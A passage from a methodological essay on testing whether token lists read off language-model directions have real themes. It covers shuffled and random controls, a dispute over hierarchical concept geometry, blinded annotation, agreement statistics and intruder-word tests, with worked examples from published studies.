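Swapping names only between equally common tokens, or only between whole words, would stop the control from looking bad simply because it contains more rare strings or fragments, but it would still separate *dog* from *Dog*. Vocabulary shuffling tests whether tokens with related meanings have related embeddings at all, which is a claim about the vocabulary as a whole.

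### Exchanging tokens between lists

A researcher who has already made many lists can also create controls by shuffling tokens between them. With 120 lists of 30 tokens, for example, the researcher could randomly reassign the 120 top-ranked tokens among the lists, then the 120 second-ranked tokens, and so on. The shuffled lists contain the same tokens overall as the real ones, including glitch tokens and fragments, but most tokens that appeared together are now in different lists.

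Shuffled controls show whether a theme belongs to particular lists or to the whole collection. If 40% of all the tokens are capitalized names, a shuffled list will have about 12 of them, and a rater may well label it "names". A real list with 12 names would then be unremarkable.

The exchange needs a large collection of lists. With 120 lists, two tokens from the same list have less than a 1% chance of ending up together again. With three, the chance is one in three, so a mixed list of 30 would still have about ten tokens from each original, and the old themes could still be recognizable. Like vocabulary shuffling, the exchange also separates near-duplicates, which makes the real lists look better than they should. A stricter version moves *thank*, *Thank* and *thanks* together as a single item.

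### A dispute over mammals and animals

A dispute over how language models represent hierarchies of concepts shows how much the choice of control matters. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) used the unembedding vectors of Gemma-2B and WordNet, a database that arranges English words from general to specific. They first *whitened* the vectors, transforming them so that the vocabulary has equal variance in every direction, and then computed a vector for each concept from its tokens.

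They claimed that the vector for a general concept, such as *animal*, is at right angles to the difference between a more specific concept and that one, such as *mammal* minus *animal*. On this account, the model represents a mammal as an animal plus a separate refinement. They also claimed that sibling categories, such as mammals, birds and fish, form the corners of a simplex (a triangle or its equivalent in more dimensions).

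In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues applied the same code to five nonsense categories of roughly 100 unrelated items each. They found the same right angles and simplices, both in these categories and when they used animal words with an untrained unembedding matrix. They argue that whitening pushes vectors toward right angles, and that random vectors in 2,048 dimensions are already nearly at right angles, with cosines of about 0.02.

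Golechha and colleagues illustrate the argument with six tokens, *a* to *f*, whose vectors are all at right angles. They call *a*, *b* and *c* "bleggs" and call *a* a "lant", which is a kind of blegg. These invented concepts are meant to satisfy Park and colleagues' rule, but they don't as written. Golechha and colleagues define the blegg vector as the sum $a+b+c$, and its dot product with $a-(a+b+c)$ is −2 rather than 0. The concepts do satisfy the rule if the blegg vector is the average of the three, which is closer to Park and colleagues' method, so the argument still holds.

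Golechha and colleagues also plotted words for joy and sadness, and objected that these opposites appeared at right angles instead of pointing in opposite directions. One of the original paper's authors replied that the plot didn't include an estimated vector for joy. When both vectors were estimated, their cosine was 0.22, and the cosine between sadness and the difference of the two was 0.68, far from a right angle. The author did agree that the first version of the paper had too few baselines.

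The revised version added several. In one, Park and colleagues replaced each concept's parent with a random concept, and the cosine was no longer near zero. They took this as a sign that the right angles were not just a product of many dimensions. But *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) points out that this result is largely trivial. If a child vector $c$ and a random vector $r$ are at right angles, then

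$$(c - r)\cdot r = c \cdot r - |r|^2 \approx -|r|^2,$$

which can't be close to zero. For vectors of equal length, the cosine is about −0.71 whatever they mean.

Shuffling the unembedding vectors among the tokens was a better test, and at first the claim failed it. The right angles remained after the shuffle because every word in a child concept also belongs to its parent. Suppose a meaningless child concept contains *dog*, *sandwich* and *running*, and its parent contains those words plus *France*, *scientist* and *diamond*. If the six token vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, the child's average and the parent's average have a dot product of 1/6. The parent's average also has a dot product of 1/6 with itself, so it is at right angles to the difference between the two averages.

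Park and colleagues estimated each concept from its own random 70% of the tokens, so that the parent's words no longer included all of the child's. The real vectors stayed nearly perpendicular, while the shuffled ones moved to a cosine of about −0.2. Sampling alone can explain this value, which they call highly nontrivial in a space with so many dimensions. For simple averages of random vectors, with twice as many words in the parent as in the child, the expected cosine is about −0.24.

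The fact that the real vectors did not move is more informative. Animal words evidently share a large component, which any 70% of them will capture. The paper's test on held-out words, which the researchers had not used to estimate the concept, supports the same conclusion. These words scored close to 1 on the concept's vector, the expected value for a member, but close to 0 after the shuffle. So the concepts correspond to real clusters in the vocabulary. The right angles are still weak evidence, since unrelated components would be nearly at right angles by default.

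Even a pattern that beats shuffled names can have an ordinary explanation. In *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, Nava and Wyart (2026) built artificial embeddings using only the fact that words closer together in WordNet tend to occur together more often in text. These embeddings showed nearly the same right angles as Gemma's. They conclude that the geometry is real, but that the model need not have a special mechanism for hierarchies. Similarly, a food-and-drink list may beat shuffled names simply because food words occur together in text.

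*Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence about hierarchies, and this evidence does not rely on right angles. The researchers studied the middle layers of models instead of the unembedding matrix. For locations, they fitted their method on Europe, the Americas and Oceania, then tested it on Asia and Africa. In Llama 3.1 8B, it chose the right parent, such as the country for a city, 68% of the time, compared with 41% for simple averaging. Editing the activations with the resulting vectors made the model favor a different parent in 67% of cases.

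### Matching the control to the claim

Whether a shuffle is a suitable control depends on the claim being tested. Vocabulary shuffling was a sensible choice for Park and colleagues, whose claim was about the arrangement of the whole vocabulary, but it would be far too easy a test of the claim that a single direction means politeness.

| Claim | Control that tests it | What could still explain a pass |
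|---|---|---|
| The theme comes from the labeled property, not from the prompts in general | Shuffle the labels | A confound that goes with the label |
| The theme does not come from a known confound, such as questions | Shuffle the labels among prompts that share the confound | A confound nobody thought of |
| The theme depends on where the direction's large entries are | Shuffle the coordinates | A few coordinates that many real directions share |
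| Tokens with related meanings have related embeddings | Shuffle the token names | Words that occur together in text |
| Each list has its own theme, not one common to the collection | Exchange tokens between lists | Near-duplicates that the exchange separated |
| The list is clearer than the vocabulary's clusters alone would make it | Isotropic random directions | A theme common to many directions in the layer |
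| The list is clearer than the layer's overall statistics would make it | Covariance-matched random directions | The particular texts behind the direction |
| A geometric pattern comes from a real hierarchy of concepts | Invented concepts with the same sizes and overlaps | Words that occur together in text |

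## Asking blinded people to name a theme

Control lists help only if people read them the same way they read the real ones. A reader may keep looking for a theme in a list they know came from a trained model, but dismiss four related verbs as a coincidence if they know the list came from a random vector. Blind rating prevents this because the raters don't know which lists are controls or what theme the researcher expects.

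### Thirty tokens at a time

In the main human comparison of real and random token lists, Geva and colleagues gave their lists to graduate students in natural language processing. For each vector, a student read the top 30 tokens, looked for patterns shared by at least four tokens, and assigned each token to a pattern or left it blank. The student then classified each pattern as semantic, such as mammals, or syntactic, such as past-tense verbs. WikiLM had a third class, names, because names make up so much of that model's vocabulary.

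The lists came from 160 value vectors in WikiLM, 120 in GPT-2, and ten random vectors (apparently per model). The random vectors' entries had the same mean and standard deviation as those of the real vectors.

| Lists | Tokens assigned to a pattern | Patterns per list | Tokens per pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiLM, value vectors | 55.1% | 1.5 | 11 |
| WikiLM, random vectors | 22.7% | about 0.5 | about 14 |
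| GPT-2, value vectors | 37% | 1.1 | 10 |
| GPT-2, random vectors | 16% | about 0.5 | about 10 |

The last column follows from the other two. Students found patterns in random lists less than half as often as in real ones, but the patterns they did find covered about as many tokens, so a random vector can apparently give quite a solid theme.

The type of pattern matters more than the totals suggest. Students found no semantic or syntactic patterns in WikiLM's random lists, so names account for the whole 22.7%. In GPT-2, semantic patterns covered 24.9% of the tokens in real lists and 4% in random ones. Other patterns covered about 12% in both, and these should be syntactic because GPT-2 had no separate class for names. So GPT-2's value vectors produced more semantic patterns than random vectors did, but not more syntactic ones. This experiment isn't evidence that GPT-2 lists of plural nouns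 or past-tense verbs are rare by chance.

The share of tokens in a pattern also varied by layer, from 40% to 70% in WikiLM and from 20% to 65% in GPT-2. The weakest GPT-2 layers were barely above the 16% for random vectors. With only ten lists per layer, some of this variation is noise.

Geva and colleagues also had students annotate the combined output of whole feed-forward blocks, using ten outputs from each layer. Students assigned 39.4% of these tokens to a pattern in WikiLM and 46% in GPT-2, but the most common pattern was "stopwords/punctuation". Without that pattern, the shares fall to 19.7% and 11.8%, slightly below those for random vectors. In GPT-2, these outputs therefore do much better than chance if a list like *the, of, and* counts as a theme, and slightly worse if it doesn't. Since these outputs certainly affect the model's predictions, a direction can matter even when its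 token list looks no better than a random one.

Geva and colleagues argue that the task, which took 8.5 minutes per vector, is hard enough for people to miss real patterns, so the results underestimate how many vectors express a concept. The tokens come without context, and many are rare words, word fragments or words with several meanings. Some patterns, such as "villages in Europe near rivers", also require special knowledge to recognize.

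The students probably did miss some patterns. But they must also have missed some in the random lists, which contain the same kinds of tokens, so catching more might not have widened the gap between real and random lists. A reader who would accept a theme as specific as European riverside villages would also accept a huge number of others, any of which could appear by chance, so better-informed annotators would find more accidental patterns as well as more real ones.

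### Ten control lists

A student who notices one pattern in a list assigns ten tokens at once, so the proper unit for the margin of error is the list, not the token. If the 300 tokens in ten lists of 30 were independent, the 16% for GPT-2's random vectors would have a margin of about 4 percentage points. Suppose instead that five of the lists had a pattern that covered about a third of their tokens and the other five had none. The average would still be 16%, but the margin would be about 12 points, giving a range from 4% to 28%.

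The gap between 37% and 16% would probably remain after that correction, as would the larger gap in WikiLM. The experiment is good evidence that value vectors, as a group, give more themed lists than random vectors do.

It is much weaker evidence about how often a random vector gives a list with a *semantic* theme, which a reader needs to know to judge a particular list. For GPT-2, the 4% amounts to about 12 tokens. Because each pattern needs at least four tokens, these came from at most three patterns, and possibly from one. For WikiLM, there were no semantic patterns in ten lists, but that would happen about one time in 20 even if the true rate were as high as 26%.

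A minimum of four tokens out of 30 is lenient. In the earlier calculation, a reader with 200 categories in mind would find four tokens from the same category in 44% of arbitrary lists. Raising the minimum to six might not change the results much here, though, because the patterns in random lists averaged about ten tokens or more. The students recorded which tokens belonged to which pattern, so anyone with the annotation sheets could apply the higher minimum without asking people to read the lists again.

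Any lack of blinding would be harder to repair. Geva and colleagues don't say whether the students knew that some lists were random, how many students took part, or whether two students read the same list. The printed instructions are to identify repetitive patterns in a list of 30 English words. Students may leave a word blank, but nothing in the instructions suggests that a whole list might have no pattern. That wording would encourage students to find patterns in both kinds of list. If they also knew which lists were random, they may have tried less hard on those, which would exaggerate the gap. They evidently didn't dismiss the random lists outright, since they found about five patterns in each set of ten.

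### Stretching "positions/directions"

The fully annotated WikiLM list mentioned earlier shows how much the number of tokens that fit a theme depends on how broad the theme is. Its 24 "positions/directions" tokens are *front, ahead, forward, preceded, Before, before, rear, fore, Past, prior, anterior, upperparts, lead, backwards, aft, preceding, upstream, posterior, Pre, north, east, Then, northbound, leading*.

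Most readers would agree that the list relates to order or position, a label that covers at least three narrower themes. Eleven tokens concern the front or back of something, including *rear*, *aft* and *leading*. Eight concern order in time, such as *before*, *prior* and *Then*. Three are compass directions, which is too few to count as a pattern. *Upperparts* and *upstream* fit none of the three very well.

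A second pattern, "naming", contains only *Name*, *surname* and *name*, although the instructions require four tokens. *Etymology* could have been the fourth, but the annotator left it blank.

| How to count | Tokens in a pattern |
|---|---|
| As annotated | 27 of 30 (90%) |
| Without "naming", which is too small | 24 of 30 (80%) |
| Front and back, and order in time, as separate patterns | 19 of 30 (63%) |

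The broad reading is defensible. English often uses the same words for space and time, such as *before* and *ahead*, so the model may well represent the two together. But an annotator who accepts "positions/directions" for a real list has to accept similarly broad themes for the controls, and written instructions rarely specify how broad a theme can be.

Variants of a word also inflate the count. *Before* and *before*, *preceded* and *preceding*, *lead* and *leading*, and *north* and *northbound* take up eight of the 24 places.

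Descriptions meant to help the annotator can introduce errors. WikiLM has many unusual words, so Geva and colleagues attached a short description to each token, taken automatically from WordNet or Wikipedia. These described *hind* as a spotted fish and *prior* as the head of a religious order. The annotator ignored the description of *prior* and put the word under positions, but left *hind* blank, although its sense in "hind legs" would fit that theme as well as anything on the list.

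### Blind annotators and random directions in BERT

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues ran a study that was blind in the most important respect. They used BERT, a language model from 2018 that turns a whole sentence into a vector of 768 numbers. They collected 624,712 sentences from four sources (Quora questions, two sets of Wikipedia text, and novels), ranked the sentences from each source by how far their vectors pointed along a given direction, and read the top ten. The top ten resemble a nearest-token list, with sentences in place of tokens.

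Some of the directions were single neurons, meaning one of the 768 coordinates, and others were random. For comparison, the researchers made sets of ten sentences drawn at random. Two of them annotated each set, looking for any property that at least three of the ten sentences shared. They knew which source the sentences came from but not whether a direction had selected them.

| Source of the ten sentences | Both found a pattern | Neither did | Only one did | Average size of a pattern |
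|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron (25 sets) | 20 | 3 | 2 | 6.8 sentences |
| Random direction (33 sets) | 27 | 0 | 6 | 6.9 sentences |
| Random sentences (29 sets) | 4 | 14 | 11 | 5.1 sentences |

Random directions did as well as neurons. Both annotators found a pattern in 82% of the random directions' sets, and at least one annotator found a pattern for every random direction. If Bolukbasi and colleagues had compared neurons only with random sentences, the result would have been 80% for neurons against 14% for random sentences, which looks like excellent evidence that neurons have meanings. Token lists can mislead in the same way when the only control is a random sample of the vocabulary.

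The patterns also varied between text sources. For neuron 221, the top Quora questions asked about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from one Wikipedia set described events on particular dates, and those from novels described people taking things out of pockets and briefcases. On average, a neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns across the four sources.

Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this mainly to clustering. BERT gives similar sentences similar vectors, so they tend to rank high together, just as related tokens do in the list for a random direction. To check this, the team compared the distances among a direction's top sentences with the distances from each top sentence to its nearest neighbors. The two sets of distances overlapped more for directions with a pattern than for those without.

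Most of the patterns the annotators saw, such as sentences about songs, were therefore really there. Blinding stops raters from favoring the real lists, and a second rater catches some associations that only the first rater sees, but only the comparison with random directions reveals when chance has put related items together.

The study is consistent with the results for GPT-2 and WikiLM, where real vectors beat random ones. Sentences from a single source resemble one another more than tokens in a vocabulary do, which makes chance themes more likely. A coordinate of BERT's last layer is also a different kind of direction from a value vector. Neither result will necessarily carry over to a new kind of direction, so researchers who work with one have to run the comparison again.

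Annotators also differed in how readily they saw patterns. Two of the six found about 0.6 patterns per direction, three found between 0.8 and 1, and one found 1.6. Bolukbasi and colleagues suggest that some patterns came more from an annotator's imagination than from the sentences.

### Ratings or marked patterns

Raters can also score the whole list instead of marking tokens. Hoyle, Goel and colleagues (2021), in *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?*, used a three-point scale for topics, each shown as ten words. "Very related" meant most of the words were clearly related and it would be easy to describe how. "Somewhat related" allowed a few ambiguous, generic or unrelated words, and "not very related" meant the words had no obvious relationship. The instructions gave examples of each rating, including a list of art words that counted as "very related" even though it contained *fossils*.

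Hoyle and colleagues had at least fifteen people rate each topic, a number they chose by simulating how many raters they would need to detect a modest difference between two topic models. To measure agreement, they correlated each person's ratings with the average of everyone else's and got 0.75.

Ratings are quick. The raters took eight or nine minutes for about a dozen lists, roughly the time the graduate students needed for one, although the students' lists had 30 tokens instead of ten. But a single score can't show what a rater saw. A list with four kinds of tea among 26 unrelated tokens and a list with 20 tokens loosely connected with travel might both be rated "somewhat related".

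The extra points on a five-point scale are hard to define, and Hoyle and colleagues labeled only the two ends when they tried one. The ratings mostly agreed less well with automatic measures of coherence, and on the combined data the correlation with one standard measure fell from 0.44 to 0.30. This is weak evidence against five points, because the paper's main finding is that automatic measures are a poor substitute for human judgment, and because the labels changed along with the number of points.

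In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) studied lists of words that occurred unusually often in texts about a given concept, in work for the company Guide Labs. Nine people saw only the words, wrote a name for them, and rated from 1 to 5 whether they formed a recognizable concept. The average rating was 3.52. Of the 303 responses, 55% were a 4 or 5, 27% were a 3, and 17% were a 1 or 2.

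All 100 lists came from concepts in the company's own library, which had already passed several quality filters. The test included no lists of unrelated words, so we can't tell how much of the 55% came from people recognizing a concept where there was none.

Finer scales have the same limitation. In *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), paid online workers wrote a description of each unit and rated its interpretability from 0 to 100. Randomly chosen neurons averaged 32.6, and randomly chosen features from sparse autoencoders averaged 52.8. The 20-point difference is informative because the same people rated both on the same scale. But whether 32.6 is a hopeless score or a fairly good one depends on what a random direction would have scored.

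| Method | What it records | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Three-point rating | A quick overall judgment, with a definition for each point | Hides which tokens fit and what the theme is |
| Five-point or 0–100 rating | Finer differences, if raters use the scale consistently | Points in the middle rarely have a clear meaning |
| Pattern marking | The theme and every token that fits it | Slow, and sensitive to how broad a theme may be |

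For token lists, it makes sense to collect both marked patterns and a three-point rating. The rating takes a few seconds once a rater has marked the tokens. With the marks, the researcher can later change the minimum size of a theme, count variants such as *lead* and *leading* once, or check whether two people who gave the same rating were looking at different tokens.

### Preparing the lists

In a blind study, one person makes the lists, gives each one a code and keeps the key. The lists need the same number of tokens, in the same order of rank, with spaces and fragments treated the same way. Raters should not see file names, layer numbers, scores or concept names. The real and control lists also need the same processing, so if the researcher removes glitch tokens from one set, they have to be removed from the other.

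Small leaks in blinding are easy to miss. In *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), raters saw features in random order, without knowing which autoencoder, layer or part of the model each came from. According to a footnote, a debugging problem led them to rate one group of features from the Gemma model separately, so they knew which part of the model those came from. The leak probably did little harm to a comparison between two types of autoencoder, and because the paper discloses it, readers can judge for themselves.

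Real and control lists should appear in one shuffled sequence, and roughly half should be controls. If nearly every list has a theme, raters may start to doubt their answers or stop considering "no theme". If too few do, raters may start to invent themes. In *Mixing syntagmatic and paradigmatic information for concept detection* (2019), people judged whether concepts were present in passages of text. The researchers adjusted the selection so that the answer would be yes about half the time, because they worried that people who kept answering no would start forcing concepts onto passages to compensate.

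More controls also make the estimate of the chance rate more precise. If half of the control lists have a theme, the margin of error falls from 31 percentage points with 10 controls to 15 with 40. With 40 real lists, 40 controls, three raters per list and 8.5 minutes per reading, the study takes 34 hours of work, which is modest for a claim about a whole model but a lot for a single list in an appendix.

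Every rater should read the same mixture of real lists and controls. If the person who found 1.6 patterns per direction in the BERT study had read mostly real lists, and someone who found 0.6 had read mostly controls, the real lists would have looked better just because of who rated them. *Jumping Ahead* (2024) compared 81 sparse autoencoders by having each of five raters judge one feature from every autoencoder, in random order, so a generous rater was generous to all of them.

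### Choosing and instructing the raters

People who built the method shouldn't rate its output if anyone else is available. In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), two of the paper's authors examined 30 randomly sampled features from each autoencoder. They set a fairly high bar and warned that they expected to have read some features overconfidently and failed to recognize some abstract ones. Readers can't tell from this warning which mistake was more common. Mixing a few dozen random directions into the same sequence would have shown how often the two raters found an explanation where there was none.

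Outsiders need enough background to recognize the tokens. Hoyle and colleagues asked raters whether they knew the words in each topic. For *spore, basidia, spores, mycologist, hyphae*, people who knew the words gave an average rating of 2.6 out of 3, compared with 2.1 from people who didn't. Raters of token lists should also know that a token can be part of a word, as *parency* is in "transparency". Asking raters whether they know the tokens helps here too, provided the researcher decides beforehand what to do with answers from those who don't.

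The instructions should define a theme, state the minimum number of tokens, and treat "no theme" as an ordinary answer. For lists of 30, something like this would do:

> Some of these lists have a theme and many do not. A theme is one property that at least six tokens share, such as a meaning, a grammatical form or a spelling. Count variants of the same word, such as *dog*, *Dog* and *dogs*, as one token. Write the theme in a few words, then mark every token that fits it. If you find no theme within five minutes, choose "no theme" and go on. Finally, rate how clear the theme is, from 1 (none) to 3 (obvious).

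Six is a judgment call, and another number would be fine if the researcher chose it before anyone read the lists. A few practice lists on unrelated subjects help people learn the task, but none of them should resemble the theme the researcher hopes to find. The researcher also shouldn't tell raters exactly how many lists are controls, because they may adjust their last few answers to match that number.

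Raters should write down the theme before they rate it, because trying to name it may show them that they have just a vague feeling that the tokens are related. If they see a suggested label first, they only have to decide whether the tokens can be made to fit it, which is far easier than finding a theme unaided.

Suggested labels are useful in a second round. In the second phase of the Guide Labs study, Madsen and colleagues asked eight people to score several candidate names for a word list, shown in random order. One name came from a language model, two usually came from people in the first phase, and two belonged to other, similar concepts. The raters didn't know where the names came from, and none of them scored their own. The names written for a list scored far above those taken from other concepts, which shows that the raters weren't approving every plausible phrase.

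The same arrangement would detect themes that are too broad. New raters could score how well "positions/directions" fits the list it was written for and several control lists, without knowing which was which. If the label fits the controls nearly as well, it gives little information about the original list, however many tokens it covers.

### Checking agreement and blinding

Two people agreeing that a list has a theme is weaker evidence than it seems if they nearly always answer yes. Fleiss's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

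$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ is the rate expected if everyone had answered at random with the same overall share of yeses. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at the chance level.

For the random directions in BERT, the two annotators agreed on 27 of 33 sets, so $p_o = 0.82$. But 60 of their 66 answers were yes, or 91%, which makes $p_e = 0.91^2 + 0.09^2 = 0.83$ and $\kappa = -0.10$. They agreed no more often than two people who each said yes to 91% of the sets without reading them. Over all 87 sets, including the neurons and random sentences, kappa is 0.48, which is moderate agreement, largely because the annotators could tell sets that came from a direction from random sentences. Since kappa depends so much on the mix of sets, a researcher should report it for the real lists, the controls and both together,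 along with the raw counts.

Kappa for yes-or-no answers doesn't show whether raters found the *same* theme. In the BERT figures, a set counts if both annotators found a pattern, even if one saw questions about India and the other saw questions about exams. In a small study, someone who doesn't know which lists are real can read each pair of themes and decide whether they match.

A larger study can measure how similar the wording is. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026), a study of image models, used a sentence encoder to turn people's descriptions of each feature into vectors and averaged the cosines between them. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) similarly treated a low spread among descriptions as a sign that raters saw the same thing. Such numbers need a baseline, because any two short phrases have some similarity. *Capability ≠ Interpretability*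 also scored descriptions against images, and estimated chance for that score by pairing descriptions with images from other features. These mismatched pairs averaged 0.19, while the models scored from 0.13 to 0.35, so some models did worse than the mismatched pairs. For token lists, the baseline can be the similarity between themes that two people wrote for different lists.

The last step is to check whether the blinding worked. After all the themes and ratings have been collected, raters go through the lists again and guess which are real. With 40 real lists and 40 controls, a rater who is only guessing will get 40 right on average, and 49 or more about 3% of the time.

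Raters may guess correctly which lists are real because the real ones have clearer themes, so a high score doesn't necessarily mean the blinding failed. The lists a rater marked "no theme" provide a better check. If the rater can still pick out the real ones among those, they must be using some other clue, such as odd strings that appear only in the controls, and it is worth finding out what it was.

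## Asking people to spot the token that does not belong

A rater who names a theme for a token list can hardly be wrong, because there is no correct answer to check the theme against. The *intrusion test* gives raters a question that has a correct answer. The researcher takes a few tokens from a list, adds one from elsewhere, shuffles them and asks the rater which one doesn't belong.

*Reading Tea Leaves* (Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2009) introduced the test to check whether people could make sense of topic models. The test adds an intruder to the five most probable words in a topic. In *dog, cat, horse, apple, pig, cow*, most people pick *apple*. In *car, teacher, platypus, agile, blue, Zaire*, the words have little in common, so people typically choose at random. A topic's score is the share of raters who find the intruder. Random guessing finds it 17% of the time among six words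 and 20% among five, the more common number in later studies.

Raters can still invent a theme, but it helps them only if it separates the list from the intruder. Suppose the researcher draws *river, bank, current* and *purple* from an arbitrary list, and the intruder is *lake*. A rater who decides that the theme is water will choose *purple* and be wrong. The same rater might be right with a different intruder, but if the list's tokens are no more related to one another than to the intruder, raters who look for a theme will do no better on average than if they guessed.

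The test can also expose a stray word in an otherwise coherent list. One topic from the *New York Times* included *committee, legislation, proposal, republican* and *taxis*. Seven of the eight raters picked *taxis* as the word that did not belong, although the topic model had included it in the topic. Someone asked only to label the list might well have written "politics" and ignored *taxis*.

### Scores on word embeddings

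Sorting a vocabulary by one coordinate of a word embedding gives the list of tokens nearest to that axis by dot product. Tests of such coordinates are therefore the closest precedent for testing a language model's token lists.

Faruqui, Tsvetkov and colleagues (2015), in *Sparse Overcomplete Word Vector Representations*, turned ordinary word vectors into longer ones in which more than 90% of the entries are zero. To test whether the new coordinates were easier to interpret, they asked three judges to pick out an intruder placed among the top four words on a coordinate. They used 25 coordinates from each of four embeddings, starting with those whose values varied most. The judges found 57% of the intruders for the ordinary vectors and 71% for the sparse ones. The paper's text describes this as a rise in agreement between judges, but its table shows that these figures are accuracies; agreement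 rose from 70% to 77%.

Subramanian, Pruthi and colleagues (2017) used an autoencoder to make sparse vectors in *SPINE*. They tested 300 coordinates per condition, chosen at random for the sparse vectors, and took the majority answer of three paid workers. In *Word Equations*, Templeton (2020) built vectors in which each coordinate corresponds to an English word or a grammatical property.

In *Imparting Interpretability to Word Embeddings while Preserving Semantic Structure*, Şenel, Utlu and colleagues (2018) instead trained each coordinate to match a group of words from Roget's Thesaurus. They mixed 300 questions about the resulting vectors with 300 about ordinary vectors, so that their five participants couldn't tell which embedding a question came from. The participants scored 26% to 32% on the ordinary vectors and 57% to 81% on the new ones.

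| Study | Ordinary vectors | Faruqui and colleagues' method | The study's own method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faruqui and colleagues | 57% | 71% | the same |
| Subramanian and colleagues | 23–26% | 28–42% | 68–75% |
| Templeton | 31% | 77% | 80% |
| Şenel and colleagues | 28% | not tested | 71% |

Faruqui and colleagues' method scored from 28% to 77% in different studies. The studies used different embeddings, vocabularies and numbers of coordinates, and chose the coordinates differently, so it is hard to say which difference mattered most. A score of 70% therefore means little without a comparison from the same study.

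Results also depend on how researchers combine answers, because a majority vote makes good lists look further above chance. If each of three workers independently finds the intruder 60% of the time, and their mistakes are spread evenly over the other four words, the majority answer is right 72% of the time (settling three-way splits at random). Guessing gives 20% whether researchers score individual answers or the majority answer.

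In Subramanian and colleagues' results, raters sometimes agreed on a wrong answer. For ordinary GloVe vectors, a widely used word embedding, the majority answer was right only 23% of the time. Yet all three workers chose the same word in 22% of questions, compared with the 4% expected from independent guessing. The workers must often have seen the same false theme or noticed the same odd-looking word. If the researchers had asked only whether the words had a theme, this agreement might have looked like evidence that they did.

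*Exploring Interpretability of Independent Components of Word Embeddings* (2022) therefore counts how often annotators agreed on the right word and how often on a wrong one. It uses independent component analysis, a method for finding directions along which the data vary independently. The resulting components did better than the original coordinates, but usually only one end of each was interpretable. Because the test covered both ends, at most about half of the lists were expected to be interpretable. A study of token lists should likewise report the two ends separately, since an average could hide one very clear end.

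### The test on language models

Published intrusion tests of nearest-token lists from language models are hard to find. The closest recent example, *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025), used text excerpts instead of single tokens. It tested 56 features that sparse autoencoders had learned from SmolLM2, a small language model. Each question had four excerpts that activated a feature, with the relevant tokens highlighted, and one intruder that didn't. The intruder had random tokens highlighted so that missing highlights wouldn't give it away.

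The human score was 65%, and 78% on the excerpts that activated the features most strongly. Paulo and Belrose did the human ratings themselves, so outsiders might have scored differently. They answered 10 to 20 questions about most features. They mixed questions about different features, because someone who sees several questions about one feature in a row may learn its theme.

They also gave the test to language models. In one variant, the intruder activated the feature *more* strongly than the other four excerpts did. One model found only about 13% of these intruders, well below the 20% expected from guessing, perhaps because a strong example looks more typical of the theme than a weak one. A score below 20% can therefore mean that the intruder fits the theme too well.

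### Choosing the intruder

Chang and colleagues drew each intruder from words that had a low probability in the topic being tested but a high probability in another. This made the intruder unlikely to fit the theme, while keeping raters from picking it out just because it was rare. Faruqui and colleagues adapted this rule for embeddings by taking a word from the bottom half of the ranking on the coordinate being tested that was also in the top 10% on another.

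That second condition would exclude almost nothing in a language model, because even the smallest GPT-2 has so many value vectors that practically every token will be in the top 10% for at least one of them. A stricter rule is to take the intruder from the top 30 of another list in the study, but only if it falls in the bottom half of the list under test. Otherwise, the intruder may fit the tested list's theme. Chang and colleagues suspected this problem in one of their topic models, whose topics were correlated.

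The very bottom of the ranking is also a poor source, because the tokens there may have a theme of their own. If a direction runs from hot to cold, its last tokens could be *icy* and *frozen*, which a rater may reasonably group with *hot* and *boiling*. A random draw from the whole bottom half will rarely pick such tokens.

The intruder should also look like the other tokens. If the list consists of common lowercase words, the intruder should be one too, and if the list contains fragments, some of the intruders should be fragments. Templeton kept only lowercase alphabetic words of more than one letter, but in his sample question, *beetle, insect, devote, bee, ants*, the word *devote* still stands out because it is the only verb. Faruqui and colleagues' example, *naval, industrial, technological, marine, identity*, has a similar problem, since *identity* is the only word that can't be an adjective.

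Near-duplicates make the intruder easier to find, even when it is well matched. Hoyle and colleagues' sample question contains *painting, paintings* and *painter*, alongside *literary, poems* and the intruder *casualties*. A rater who recognized only the shared letters could rule out half of the words.

The "positions/directions" token list from WikiLM can produce both a bad question and a good one. The intruders here are invented, and the rater would see the five words in random order.

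| | Tokens from the list | Intruder | What is enough to find it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad question | before, Before, preceded, preceding | Kowalski | Seeing that the other four form two pairs of similar words, or that only one is a surname |
| Good question | anterior, prior, rear, upstream | bitter | Seeing that the other four concern position or order |

The good question also tests whether "positions/directions" is too broad a theme. If raters reliably choose *bitter*, they can see what *prior* and *upstream* have in common without anyone suggesting a label.

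### How many tokens to draw

Taking the top four tokens from a list of 30 is simple, but they may all be variants of one word, and the test then ignores the other 26. Drawing four at random from all 30 samples the whole list, but it makes the test much harder to pass. Suppose an ideal rater recognizes the theme whenever at least two of the four tokens share it, and then guesses among the words that don't fit. If three tokens fit, the rater guesses between the fourth and the intruder. If fewer than two fit, the rater guesses among all five words.

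| Tokens out of 30 that share the theme | Chance that all four drawn fit | Best expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.8% | 27% |
| 20 | 18% | 51% |
| 24 | 39% | 66% |
| 27 | 64% | 81% |
| 30 | 100% | 100% |

The patterns that annotators found in GPT-2's lists covered about ten tokens on average, so even an ideal rater would score only 27% on a list with such a pattern. A list can therefore have a theme and still get a low score on random draws, because the theme covers only some of its tokens.

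A reasonable compromise is to merge variants of the same word and then draw four tokens at random from the ten highest-ranked that remain. Hoyle and colleagues did something similar, drawing five of a topic's top ten words for each question. Choosing four tokens because they fit would be a mistake, since anyone could pick *river*, *bank* and *current* from an arbitrary list and make a question that people pass.

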